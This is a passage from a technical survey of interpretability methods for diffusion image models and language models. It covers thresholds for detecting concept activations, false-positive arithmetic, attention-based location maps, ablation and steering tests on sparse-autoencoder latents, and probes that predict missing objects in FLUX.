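Here D is the whole validation set, including examples with and without the concept. The threshold changes with the timestep, which is sensible, but an average gives little indication of how many false detections to expect.

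If a latent is active on 1% of patches with a typical strength of 10, its average is 0.1. With the threshold set at that average, a patch needs only a hundredth of the typical strength to count as a detection. The threshold also depends on the mix of images. Doubling the share of dog images in the validation set would roughly double the threshold for a good "dog" latent, even with the same network.

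The rule works as well as it does because SAEs set most activations to exactly zero. An activation of zero can't exceed the average, so the false-positive rate can't be higher than the share of concept-free patches on which the latent is active. This limit doesn't apply to a probe or a difference of means. If its scores on concept-free patches form a symmetrical bell curve, half of them lie above their average.

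Flagging a patch when any one of several latents exceeds its average adds more false positives. If each of five latents wrongly flags 2% of patches, and their errors are independent, the combined rule wrongly flags 9.6%.

In the examples from Cassano and colleagues, the flagged patches were scattered at early timesteps and concentrated on the object at later ones. The masks also missed patches that mattered. When the researchers tried to erase an object by replacing the flagged patches, widening the mask by one patch in every direction raised the success rate from 49% to 85%. But with the wider mask, a single false detection away from the image border marks nine patches.

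A better threshold starts from the error rate that the user can accept. For each concept c and timestep t, researchers collect scores from concept-free examples and choose τ so that

P(score > τ(c, t) | concept absent, timestep t) = α

For a false-positive rate of 1% (α = 0.01), the threshold is the 99th percentile of the concept-free scores. Each timestep needs its own threshold because scores drift during a run. For example, the probes of Baek and colleagues pointed strongly to omission in the early steps whether or not the object later appeared.

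Researchers then have to measure the error rate on different images from the ones they used to set the threshold, or the measured rate will tend to be too low. The estimate is uncertain even with 1,000 concept-free images. If 5 of them produce a false detection, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.2%.

### Evidence for a very high cut-off

The study by Goldberg and colleagues is the best evidence that a useful cut-off can lie far above the average. They tested the CLIP image encoder, a text-embedding model and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. None of these is a denoiser, so the study's exact figures may not apply to diffusion models.

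Scores on tokens without the concept formed a rough bell curve around zero. Most scores on tokens that belonged to the concept fell within the same range, but some formed a long upper tail. On OpenSurfaces, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 2% cut-off described earlier, but most images that contained the concept had at least one token above it. A detector can therefore use the highest "dog" score alone to decide whether an image contains a dog.

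In the earlier example of the dog in the car mirror, a moderate cut-off would report both "Animal" and "Person", but a cut-off in the extreme tail of the scores would report only "Animal".

Goldberg and colleagues compared the highest-token rule with several alternatives, including the average score over all tokens and simply asking the model whether the concept was present. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) and sensitivity R (the share of the concept's images that the detector finds):

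F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For linear probes on the Llama model, the results on three sets of photographs were:

| Dataset | Average over tokens | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

They then varied the cut-off. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded it. Lowering it further let in more correct tokens, but the extra false ones hurt detection more than the correct ones helped. A fixed setting of 10% beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets.

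With SAE latents, however, the choice of fraction made little difference, probably because SAEs already remove most weak activations. Detection was still competitive. Much of the research on detection in diffusion models uses SAEs, so this work may gain less from a very high cut-off than these results suggest.

### How attention stretches the upper tail

Goldberg and colleagues also explain mathematically how the tail can form. They consider an attention head that matches tokens by their scores on a concept direction and writes its output along the same direction. If sᵢ is the score of token i, the head changes it to

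sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ)

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each token i, and the positive constants λ and γ set the strength of the effect. A high-scoring token attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger addition.

Take 20 tokens, of which 18 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with λ and γ both equal to 1.

| Score before | Addition | Score after |
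|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 3.46 |

The gap between the two lower scores grows from 1 to 1.47, and the gap between the two higher scores from 1 to 1.84. Goldberg and colleagues prove that such a head widens every gap. Gaps near the top widen fastest when a few scores are high and many are low.

The effect fades after enough layers, when high-scoring tokens attend almost entirely to the highest-scoring one and receive nearly the same addition. Their scores keep rising, but the differences between them become small relative to the scores. In the models the researchers studied, the tail separated before this happened.

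They found heads of roughly this kind for every concept in every model, and disabling those heads shrank the gaps more than disabling random ones. But the theory doesn't explain why tokens that belong to the concept start with higher scores, which is what matters most for spurious activations. The equation contains only scores, so a false score of 2 would grow just as much as a correct one. If a leash raises the "dog" score enough in an early layer, attention could push that error into the tail of the distribution too.

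Diffusion transformers also rely on attention, so they could plausibly have a similar tail. But heavy noise could change which tokens start out highest, and researchers would need to compare the tail with labelled images at each timestep before trusting it.

### Rare concepts

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong most of the time if the concept is rare. Suppose 2% of images contain a concept, and researchers are choosing between two cut-offs. The lower one finds 90% of those images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The higher one finds only 60% but wrongly flags 0.5%. In 10,000 images, of which 200 contain the concept, they would perform as follows:

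| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 180 | 120 |
| False detections | 490 | 49 |
| Precision | 27% | 71% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| F1 if half of the images contained the concept | 0.92 | 0.75 |

With the lower cut-off, nearly three of every four detections are false, although the detector classifies 95% of concept-free images correctly. There are 49 times as many concept-free images as images with the concept, so even a 5% error rate on them produces more false detections than correct ones.

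The last two rows show why a published F1 score can mislead. The lower cut-off looks better on a test set in which half the images contain the concept, but the higher one is better in use, where only 2% do. Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 on validation images, as Goldberg and colleagues do in their main experiments, therefore works well only if the concept is about as common in use as in validation.

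Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are more useful to publish than F1 or precision alone, because readers can calculate the precision for their own case. If a fraction p of images contains the concept, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

This assumes the images in use resemble the test images in other ways. If they contain more leads, for example, f itself may rise.

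### Many patches in one image

A false-positive rate per patch can also look much better than it is. With a 16 × 16 grid, a detector makes 256 decisions about each image. If each concept-free patch has a 2% chance of a false detection, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a concept-free image is

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994

A detector that reports a dog whenever any patch exceeds the cut-off would therefore flag 99% of images without dogs. Lowering that to 5% would require a rate per patch of about 0.02%, or one patch in 5,000.

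Real patches aren't independent, because neighbouring patches often show the same texture and share information through attention. If false detections always came in blocks of 16 patches, there would be only 16 independent chances for a false detection, and the detector would flag 28% of concept-free images. The true figure depends on the network, the concept and the timestep, so researchers have to measure it.

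The direct way to set the threshold is to base it on the highest score in each concept-free image. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of those maxima, 5% of concept-free images exceed it, even when the scores of different patches are correlated. A detector that checks every timestep needs a threshold based on the highest score in each whole concept-free run, with each score first measured relative to the normal range for its timestep.

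Another option is to flag an image only when several patches are flagged. At a false-positive rate of 2% per patch, a concept-free image has about five false detections on average. Requiring at least 12 flagged patches would bring the share of concept-free images flagged below 1% if the errors were independent. But this rule would usually miss an object that covers fewer than 12 patches, or about 5% of the image, and it would do little to prevent false positives when errors come in large clumps.

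### Maps that spread onto similar objects

A detector can correctly detect a dog in an image but mark the wrong place. This is a common problem for methods that use attention to locate what a word refers to, such as *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) for diffusion transformers.

One method adds extra tokens for chosen words, such as "cat" and "sky". These tokens receive information from the image and from one another, but the image tokens receive none from them, so the picture stays the same. At each layer, the method takes the dot product of each image patch's attention output with each word's, which gives a map of the image for each word. A high value suggests that the patch shows what the word describes. On real photographs with added noise, the maps were most accurate at intermediate noise levels, not the lowest ones.

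Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *AnchorDiff*, tested such maps on 1,272 images that each contained two or three similar things, such as a lion and a tiger, or an apple, a tomato and an orange. For each word, they calculated what share of the map's total response on the labelled objects fell on the wrong ones. A map that responded equally to every object would score about 55%.

| Method | Response on the wrong objects |
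|---|---|
| Attention maps from Stable Diffusion XL, a U-Net | 50.7% |
| Attention maps from Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 28.5% |
| Attention outputs, as in ConceptAttention, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 26.4% |
| AnchorDiff on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 12.2% |

The U-Net's maps barely distinguished the similar objects. The newer model did better, but about a quarter of its response still fell in the wrong place, partly because similar objects produce similar activations. In Zhang and Zhang's measurements, the cosine similarity of attention outputs averaged 0.79 for two patches of the same object and 0.67 for patches of two similar objects.

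The map's peak was more reliable than the map as a whole. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the peak fell inside the correct object for 90% of 2,842 image-word pairs. Goldberg and colleagues similarly found that the highest scores were the most reliable in other kinds of models.

Zhang and Zhang use this by keeping only the peak and spreading the mark outward from it. The mark spreads between two patches only if they have similar attention outputs and also distribute their own attention over the image in a similar way. The second condition separates objects well because patches on a lion and a tiger may look alike but tend to attend to different parts of the image.

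The method depends entirely on the peak. If the peak for "lion" lies on the tiger, the mark will spread over the tiger and produce a neat but wrong outline. If two lions are far apart, the method may mark only one. Since every map has a highest point, it will mark something even when there is no lion.

### Normalised maps when the concept is absent

Many location maps have the same problem with absent concepts because of how researchers rescale the maps. Helbling and colleagues applied a softmax across the words on a list, which turned the scores at each patch into shares that add up to 1. In their single-object tests, they assumed the object in the image was known. They put its name on the list with fixed background words such as "grass" and "sky", and marked the patches that scored above the map's average.

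The softmax helps find an object that is present. On a standard set of photographs, it raised the average overlap between the marked and true regions from 65% to 71%. But a word's share measures only how well it fits compared with the other words on the list.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the list is "dog", "grass" and "sky". On the cat, "dog" has a raw score of 2 and the other words have 0. On a real dog, "dog" would have a score of 6.

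| Patch | Words on the list | Raw "dog" score | "Dog" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog, grass, sky | 6 | 99.5% |
| Cat | dog, grass, sky | 2 | 79% |
| Cat | dog, grass, sky, cat (raw score 5) | 2 | 5% |

The raw scores differ clearly between the dog and the cat, but the softmax hides most of that difference unless "cat" is on the list. A user searching for one unwanted object can't list everything that might resemble it.

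Competition between words can also hide a concept that is present. *Segment What It Can Draw* (2026) used FLUX to find lesions in photographs of skin. In one dataset, the word "hair" scored higher than "lesion" on more than half of the lesion pixels. The direction for "lesion" also changed with the other words on the list, so the result would still partly depend on them without the softmax.

A direction based on example images worked much better. The researchers had the model generate pictures of lesions and used the difference between its activations on lesion and on skin as the direction. In Stable Diffusion 3, this raised the overlap with the true lesions from 0.25–0.45 to 0.83–0.87, where 1 is a perfect match.

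Rescaling each map separately causes a similar error. *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026) rescales each word's map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, because raw attention values aren't comparable between words. This preserves the order of the patches but discards the strength of the response, so a map with values from 0.01 to 0.03 can look identical to one with values from 1 to 3. Marking every patch above the map's own average has the same flaw, since any map that isn't uniform has patches above its average.

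A detector should therefore decide whether the concept is present before using a rescaled map to locate it. To decide this, researchers can compare the word's raw score with its scores on concept-free images at the same timestep. This accounts for differences between words without making the detector find a match in every image.

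## Testing an activation by changing it

Labels and thresholds show how often a "dog" direction scores high when there is no dog, but not what the network does with the activation. To find that out, researchers change the activation during a run and check whether the image changes.

If adding a "dog" direction makes dogs appear, this steering experiment shows that the direction can affect the image. It doesn't show that any particular activation of the direction is correct, because the direction may still score high on every photograph of a lead, including those without a dog.

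Researchers can usually learn more about a suspect score by removing the activation than by adding it, because removal shows what the activation contributed to that particular run. Adding the direction only shows what it can do at a strength they chose.

### Four combinations of correctness and effect

| | Removing it changes the concept in the image | Removing it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
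| **Correct activation** | The network detected the concept and uses the activation | The network detected the concept but doesn't need this activation |
| **Spurious activation** | The false activation helps put the concept into the image | The false activation is inert |

The earlier example of five concepts in two dimensions contains both kinds of spurious activation. The filter suppresses the false "dog" score from a cup alone, so removing that score would change nothing. The false output from a cup and a hat together passes the filter, and later layers could process it as a weak "dog" activation.

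A false activation in a diffusion model can also look correct because it changes the image to match. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studied prompts such as "a white stop sign" in FLUX.1-schnell, a fast four-step version of FLUX. The model often drew the sign red anyway, and a latent for "red" was active as it did. That activation is spurious when judged against the prompt but correct when judged against the finished image, because it helped turn the sign red. Researchers therefore need to use the prompt or the predicted clean image to label a suspect activation before they intervene.

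In the same study, suppressing a group of "cat" latents on the text tokens during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. The later activations were correct, since the user had asked for a cat and got one, even though the cat's presence no longer depended on them.

An inert spurious activation doesn't affect the image, but it will still trigger a detector. A removal test can't show whether an activation is correct or spurious (its row in the table), because only labelled evidence can establish whether the concept was present.

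### The procedure

A removal test on a suspect "dog" activation has six steps:

1. Record the latent, layer, patches and timesteps where the activation occurs, and label it correct or spurious by a stated standard.
2. Generate the image with a fixed prompt and seed. If the sampler adds fresh noise during the run, fix that noise too. Two unmodified runs should give identical images.
3. Generate it again with the activation removed.
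4. Measure the change in the dog and the change in everything else.
5. Repeat with random directions and with similar latents, changing the network's activations by the same amount each time.
6. Repeat at several strengths, and then with new seeds and prompts.

For an SAE latent with activation value aᵢ and decoder column dᵢ, the removal is

z′ = z − aᵢdᵢ

This preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If researchers instead replace z with the SAE's reconstruction minus one latent, the reconstruction error may itself change the image. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used the reconstruction in both runs, so that they differed only in the latent.

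A probe or difference-of-means direction needs a little more care, because zero may be an unusual score. If v has length one and concept-free activations average s₀ at that timestep, the removal is

z′ = z − (s − s₀)v

With a score of 3 and a concept-free average of 0.5, researchers would subtract 2.5 times v rather than 3 times.

To separate a targeted effect from general damage, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses a ratio:

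specificity = change in the target concept / average absolute change in the other concepts

An intervention that disturbs everything equally scores about 1. For images, classifiers could supply the measurements, provided that their scores are on comparable scales.

Control directions show how large an effect to expect from any change of the same size. If a suspect latent has a larger effect than all 20 controls, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Getting below 1% takes at least 100 controls. Random directions are easier to beat, because changing activations along directions in which they rarely vary may have little effect on the output. Latents that activate about as often and as strongly as the suspect are fairer controls.

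Hoang and colleagues removed nine latents that were consistently active in a language model, Gemma-2-2B, during a word-labelling task, and the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine other latents, matched for how often and how strongly they activated, accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 such sets. This rules out the explanation that removing any nine equally active latents would have caused the same drop.

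### Excessive strength and compensation

Mazur and colleagues intervene by multiplying a latent's activation by a number α. Setting α to 0 removes the activation. In many experiments they use values between −15 and −80, which replace it with a much larger push in the opposite direction. They usually apply the change to every patch and timestep. These experiments show what a latent can do when pushed this hard, which is more than the original activation did.

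Their experiment on colour shows how strength can mislead. They used eight prompts that asked for something in an unusual colour, such as a black ladybird, and ran each with 30 seeds. They set α to −80 either for the "red" latent alone or for that latent together with three latents from the text tokens. An annotator judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced each one.

| Latents changed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
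|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and three that respond more to this prompt than to a neutral one | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and three that tend to activate with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three found by tracing its causes | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

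Intervening on companions chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt nearly eliminated red objects, but did so by destroying three-quarters of the objects. A researcher who counted only red objects would rank this intervention first.

Varying the strength of the change helps to expose damage to the rest of the image. The effect is probably specific if the target concept fades at low strength while everything else stays the same, and probably not if nothing happens until the whole image breaks down. The useful range differs between latents, so at one fixed strength some can seem to have no effect and others can seem destructive.

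The table also suggests *compensation*, in which other parts of the network supply what the intervention took away. Even a strong push against the "red" latent left 43.8% of the objects red, so some of the colour evidently reached the image by other routes. Including the traced companions in the intervention reduced the share to 4.2%.

Suppose a later layer receives a "dog" signal of 1 from each of two latents, a and b, and outputs min(1, a + b). Removing either latent leaves the output at 1, so each looks unused when tested alone, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Before calling an activation unused, researchers should remove it together with other latents that respond to the same concept. They should compare the result with the effect of removing other groups of the same size, since removing more latents also does more damage.

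### Reversed signs and latents that never activate

Bal tested whether a latent that points in the right direction also behaves correctly. Bal used a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well, and trained two SAEs with 128 latents each on the network's activations. One SAE allowed four active latents per input and recovered the features well. The other allowed 13 and did worse.

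For each feature, Bal found the decoder column with the closest direction and counted it as a match if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented the feature by itself 500 times and checked whether the matching latent activated.

| SAE | Features matched, of 22 | Matches that never activated |
|---|---|---|
| Four active latents | 22 | 2 |
| Thirteen active latents | 18 | 3 |

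The two silent matches in the better SAE had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a stricter cut-off wouldn't have excluded them. The paper's headline figure of 77% (17 of 22 closest columns were silent in an earlier run) is less useful because only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 cut-off.

The silent matches occurred because the toy network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. Since ReLU passes only positive values, one such latent activated every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, which pointed the other way. Absolute cosine similarity ignores this difference in sign.

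Removing the latent when feature 8 was present did nothing, because the latent was already at zero. But adding its direction with the sign reversed raised feature 8 with a specificity of 310, so the latent was excellent for producing the feature even though it was useless for detecting it. The first version of Bal's steering code assumed a positive sign, and it measured an effect of exactly zero on a test model with a reversed match.

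A reversed sign matters for image models too. If "dog" and "tree" point in opposite directions, subtracting too much of "dog" adds "tree". A new tree in the image would then be a side effect of subtracting too much, so it wouldn't show that the original activation had been suppressing trees.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model, using 83 concepts defined by short sets of example prompts. Only seven concepts had a match, even with the cut-off lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven matching latents never activated. The true share of matching latents that never activate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 58%. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which is more worrying for anyone who names latents by their nearest direction.

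### One latent in different contexts

A latent may have a clear effect in one run and a different one in the next. Hoang and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and, each time, recorded the changes in the model's scores for every possible next word as a vector. They then compared the directions of these vectors.

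The selected latents helped control a factual attribute, the country a city belongs to. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction, as we might expect the effects of a "France" latent to do. In each type of SAE, between 14% and 36% of the latents had effects that varied along a few directions. Most of the rest had no simple pattern.

The exact count depends on the cut-offs for calling a pattern consistent, and the measure is strict. If removing "France" favours "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, the effects point in different directions even though both weaken France. An image test could have the same problem, since removing a dog may leave grass in one picture and a sofa in another. Comparing pixels would then suggest inconsistent effects, so it would be fairer to measure whether the dog disappears.

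Averaging across contexts can hide these differences. If removing a latent makes a dog more likely in half the runs and less likely in the other half, the average effect may be zero even though every effect is large. Researchers should therefore report the spread and sign of the effects. Testing one prompt with many seeds isn't enough, because the context barely changes.

### Discovery scores and intervention effects

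Researchers usually choose a latent because it activates with a concept, then assume it is also a good one to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested that assumption in four language models on eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a discovery method ranked highest barely changed this probability, even though it changed the activations four times as much as removing the latent ranked 23rd. Removing the 23rd latent raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, but those results agree with it.

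They compared two ways of predicting what would happen when they removed a latent. A linear probe used the relationship between its activation and the answer across ordinary prompts. The alternative used the network's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output F is to small changes in the activation:

change in F ≈ −aᵢ(dᵢ · ∇F)

If the latent's activation is 2 and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation, removing the latent should lower the output by about 0.2. When removal had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

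The probe's result is worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe used only the last word of the prompt, but many latents activated only on earlier words. A diffusion researcher could make a similar mistake by scoring a latent only on the patches that show a dog when its effect comes from text tokens or the background.

Discovery scores also ranked latents poorly for steering. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the gradient ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first 16 times, the discovery method did so three times and the probe once. The gradient's predictions became unreliable under strong steering. At five times a latent's highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

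Researchers could take the gradient of a classifier's "dog" score on the predicted clean image with respect to each suspect activation. This would let them screen many activations with little compute before running full interventions. But the gradient would cover only the current denoising step, so it could miss an early activation's effect on the finished image through later steps.

### Tracing what caused an activation

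Removing an activation shows its effects, but explaining a false "red" score also requires finding its source. Mazur and colleagues trace it in FLUX.1-schnell with *transcoders*. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts the output of one of the network's layers instead of reconstructing its own input. Researchers can therefore follow how one latent influences another through that layer.

For a given run, they hold the attention weights fixed and set aside constant terms. The input to the suspect latent then breaks down into a sum:

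input = Σ (earlier latent's activation × its connection to the suspect latent) + remaining terms

A positive contribution raises the suspect activation and a negative one lowers it. For the white stop sign, latents on the words "stop sign" raised the "red" latent, and latents for "white" lowered it. The false activation therefore came from co-occurrence, because stop signs in the training data are nearly always red. For each of three prompts, changing the "red" latent and three of the contributing text latents gave the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 images.

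Choosing companions by tracing was only slightly better than choosing latents that tend to activate with "red". It destroyed fewer objects, but the difference in colour accuracy was not statistically significant. For a blue strawberry, tracing destroyed the object in all 30 images, apparently because the latents that made the object red were also needed to make it a strawberry.

Tracing can also explain low scores. The researchers found a text latent, active on the word "dog", that suppressed "cat" latents. Reversing this latent alone on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog latents alone produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined test used different strengths, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of each change, but it suggests that a low "cat" score can result from suppression by another concept.

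The source of an activation also depends on the timestep. Across 20 traced image latents, text tokens supplied 89.9% of the measured influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. A suspect "dog" activation at the start of a FLUX run is therefore more likely to come from the prompt than from the noise. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text still supplied about 36% at the last step, so the timing isn't exactly the same in other models.

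A trace is only a partial explanation. For latents on image tokens, the named latents in the simplified graph accounted for 46% of the suspect latent's input, and reconstruction and truncation errors accounted for another 30%. The trace treats attention weights as fixed, so it can show that information moved from "stop sign" to a patch but not why the patch attended to those words. Each graph took about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU, which limits the method to a few important cases.

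### Measuring side effects with CASL

*CASL* tests whether changing a latent affects the intended concept more than other concepts. Its *editing precision ratio* (EPR) compares classifier scores before and after an edit:

EPR = average absolute change in the target / average absolute change in the other attributes

The experiments edited one latent per concept in small diffusion models of faces, dogs and churches. On 32 face images, the "smiling" edit had an EPR of 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods. Passing the images through the model without an edit gave 0.68, which is the more relevant baseline for a suspect latent. For "big nose" the EPR was 1.06, so the nose changed little more than unrelated features did. The best alternative method had almost the same EPR, 1.04.

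The ratio can't detect a reversed sign, because it uses absolute changes. If an edit raises the smile score by 1 on half of the faces and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the numerator is 1 even though the average effect is zero. Researchers should report the signed change alongside the ratio. They should also report each side effect separately, because one large change in age may matter more than many small changes in other attributes.

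The method also trains a mapping from latents to edits, using CLIP to reward changes that match the target description. A good EPR therefore shows that the trained edit can produce a smile, but it is little evidence that the latent's ordinary activations are correct. On a balanced test set, the top "smiling" latent alone classified faces as smiling or not with 67.1% accuracy, while 16 latents together reached 99.3%.

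The individual side effects of changing an activation are the most useful evidence of whether it is spurious. If changing "smiling" also makes people look younger, the direction probably mixes smiling with youth, so a high "smiling" score on an unsmiling young face may be spurious.

### Removing a word from the prompt

Researchers can also test where an activation comes from by changing the prompt instead of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) removes one word from the prompt, keeps the seed fixed and generates the image again. It records the cross-attention in Stable Diffusion throughout both runs and scores how much each attention head's distribution over the words changes.

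If removing the word "dog" from the prompt makes a suspect "dog" activation disappear, the activation depended on that word. If the activation remains, another word or the developing image must be supporting it. The attention heads that change most are candidates for closer study. *Patch Explorer* (2025) provides an interface for intervening on individual heads, for example to add a unicorn's horn to a horse.

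Deleting a word also changes the tokens after it, because the text encoder recomputes their representations. *STEDiff* (2026) notes that the token marking the end of the prompt often contains meaning from everything before it. Silencing "dog" only inside the denoiser would leave the meaning stored in that token. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes the same limit in language models, where silencing a word doesn't erase the information that later tokens already contain about it. Silencing therefore tests only a word's direct influence, whereas deletion also tests its influence through later tokens.

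Attention is also an imperfect measure of that influence, because a small change in attention can accompany a large change in the image. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end-of-prompt token for one from another prompt and found that the attention maps barely changed. The token's content mattered mainly through the values that attention passes on, not through the weights shown in the maps.

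Strong attention to a word doesn't mean that the user wants the object it names. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) studied prompts that mention an object while cancelling it, imagining it or using it as a figure of speech. The word still received 74–92% as much attention as in control prompts. In *Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception* (2023), attention for the word "bottle" was strong on a bird's neck, perhaps because the neck was the nearest match in the picture. An activation that follows attention in such cases may be spurious even though the prompt contains the word.

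### Images made to activate a latent

When the label itself is in doubt, researchers can search for the input that activates the latent most. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, did this for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose a timestep at which the latent was often active, then repeatedly adjusted the compressed image to raise its activation. In some runs they also added the amount of noise normally present at that timestep.

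One latent's top-scoring images had no obvious object or texture in common. The optimised images showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the top-scoring images shared that diagonal composition, so a label based on their objects would have been wrong. Steering had produced mostly uniform grey-beige images that did not reveal the diagonal.

The method can also produce results that look convincing but are wrong. Each optimisation started from an image made by steering with the same latent, and without it the results collapsed into noise. The researchers also compared versions with and without added noise and kept whichever looked better. For another latent, a muddy texture became recognisable cables only after they changed the settings. With choices like these, a researcher can stop adjusting when the image matches an expected label.

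Optimising an image pushed the diagonal latent to an extreme activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. Some network channels reached similarly high values on images with no recognisable subject, so a high activation doesn't guarantee a meaningful picture. To check the new label, researchers should collect ordinary images with and without diagonal compositions, vary the objects in them, and see whether the latent's activation follows the diagonals.

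## Predicting missing and malformed objects before the image is finished

Removing an activation shows what it contributed to one run. Reading an activation without changing it can also give early warning of an error. If an internal signal showed halfway through generation that a requested book would be missing, or that a hand would have six fingers, the system could restart with new noise or correct the image before finishing it.

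Researchers have mostly studied missing and malformed objects separately. To predict missing objects, they use a signal tied to a particular word in the prompt. To predict malformed ones, they measure how unstable the denoiser's predictions are, which can show that something is wrong but not what.

### Labelling and detecting missing objects

Baek and colleagues trained their omission probes on examples of objects that FLUX.1-Dev had drawn and objects that it had left out. To collect these examples, they generated images from prompts that named two everyday objects, then checked each finished image with an object detector and a model that answers questions about pictures. They kept an example only if both tools gave the same answer and the question-answering model's probability did not fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

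They also kept equal numbers of present and missing examples for each object, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning that some objects, such as toasters, are often left out. This left 822 examples covering 71 objects, with 168 of the examples used for validation.

The probes were trained only on the middle steps of each run. At early steps, a label taken from the finished image often doesn't match the image in progress. At late steps the labels are reliable, but the probes were less accurate. By then the denoiser is mostly refining detail, and the activations seem to carry less information about whether an object is there.

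Each probe took the word's key vector as input, which helps determine how strongly image patches attend to that word. In 300 of the 1,368 attention heads, the probe exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best head's 91.0% is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the highest of 1,368 results on a small validation set that excluded ambiguous cases.

Even the best probe would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. FLUX.1-Dev fails on 19% of two-object prompts. If a failure usually means one missing object, about one object in ten is missing. If the probe is wrong 9% of the time for both missing and present objects, then among 1,000 objects it would flag 91 of the 100 missing ones and 81 of the 900 present ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

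A simple alternative to the probe is to decode the predicted clean image and run an ordinary object detector on it. If labels from that image match the finished image 96.5% of the time in the middle steps, the detector should predict the outcome better than the best probe does, but the probe needs very little computation.

### Strengthening the signal that an object is missing

Baek and colleagues then used the omission direction to change the images. For each requested object, they shifted the key vector k of its word toward "missing":

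k ← k + ασθ

Here θ is the omission direction scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α sets the strength. They applied a very large shift, α = 5, in the 300 most accurate heads of FLUX.1-Dev during the first 15 of 30 steps.

The table shows the share of images that contained every requested object, measured with an extended version of GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check images.

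| Objects in the prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Omission direction added | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Random direction added | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Omission direction subtracted | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The random direction accounts for about 40% of the average improvement, and more than half of the improvement with six objects. Some of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing these key vectors, regardless of direction. But subtracting the omission direction nearly eliminated complete six-object images, which a general benefit from disturbance can't explain.

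In a second, more convincing control, Baek and colleagues regenerated 100 images that were each missing an object. The missing object appeared in 70% of cases when they strengthened the signal on its word, compared with 14% when they strengthened the signal on the word for an object already present. This suggests that the effect depends mainly on which word's signal is strengthened.

The direction means roughly "whatever this word names is missing", so it isn't specific to any one object. The researchers derived it from objects, but applying it to descriptive words as well raised FLUX.1-Dev's score for correct shapes from 0.50 to 0.58. It also worked in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the average score across the same object prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.64.

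### Why a false signal can improve the image

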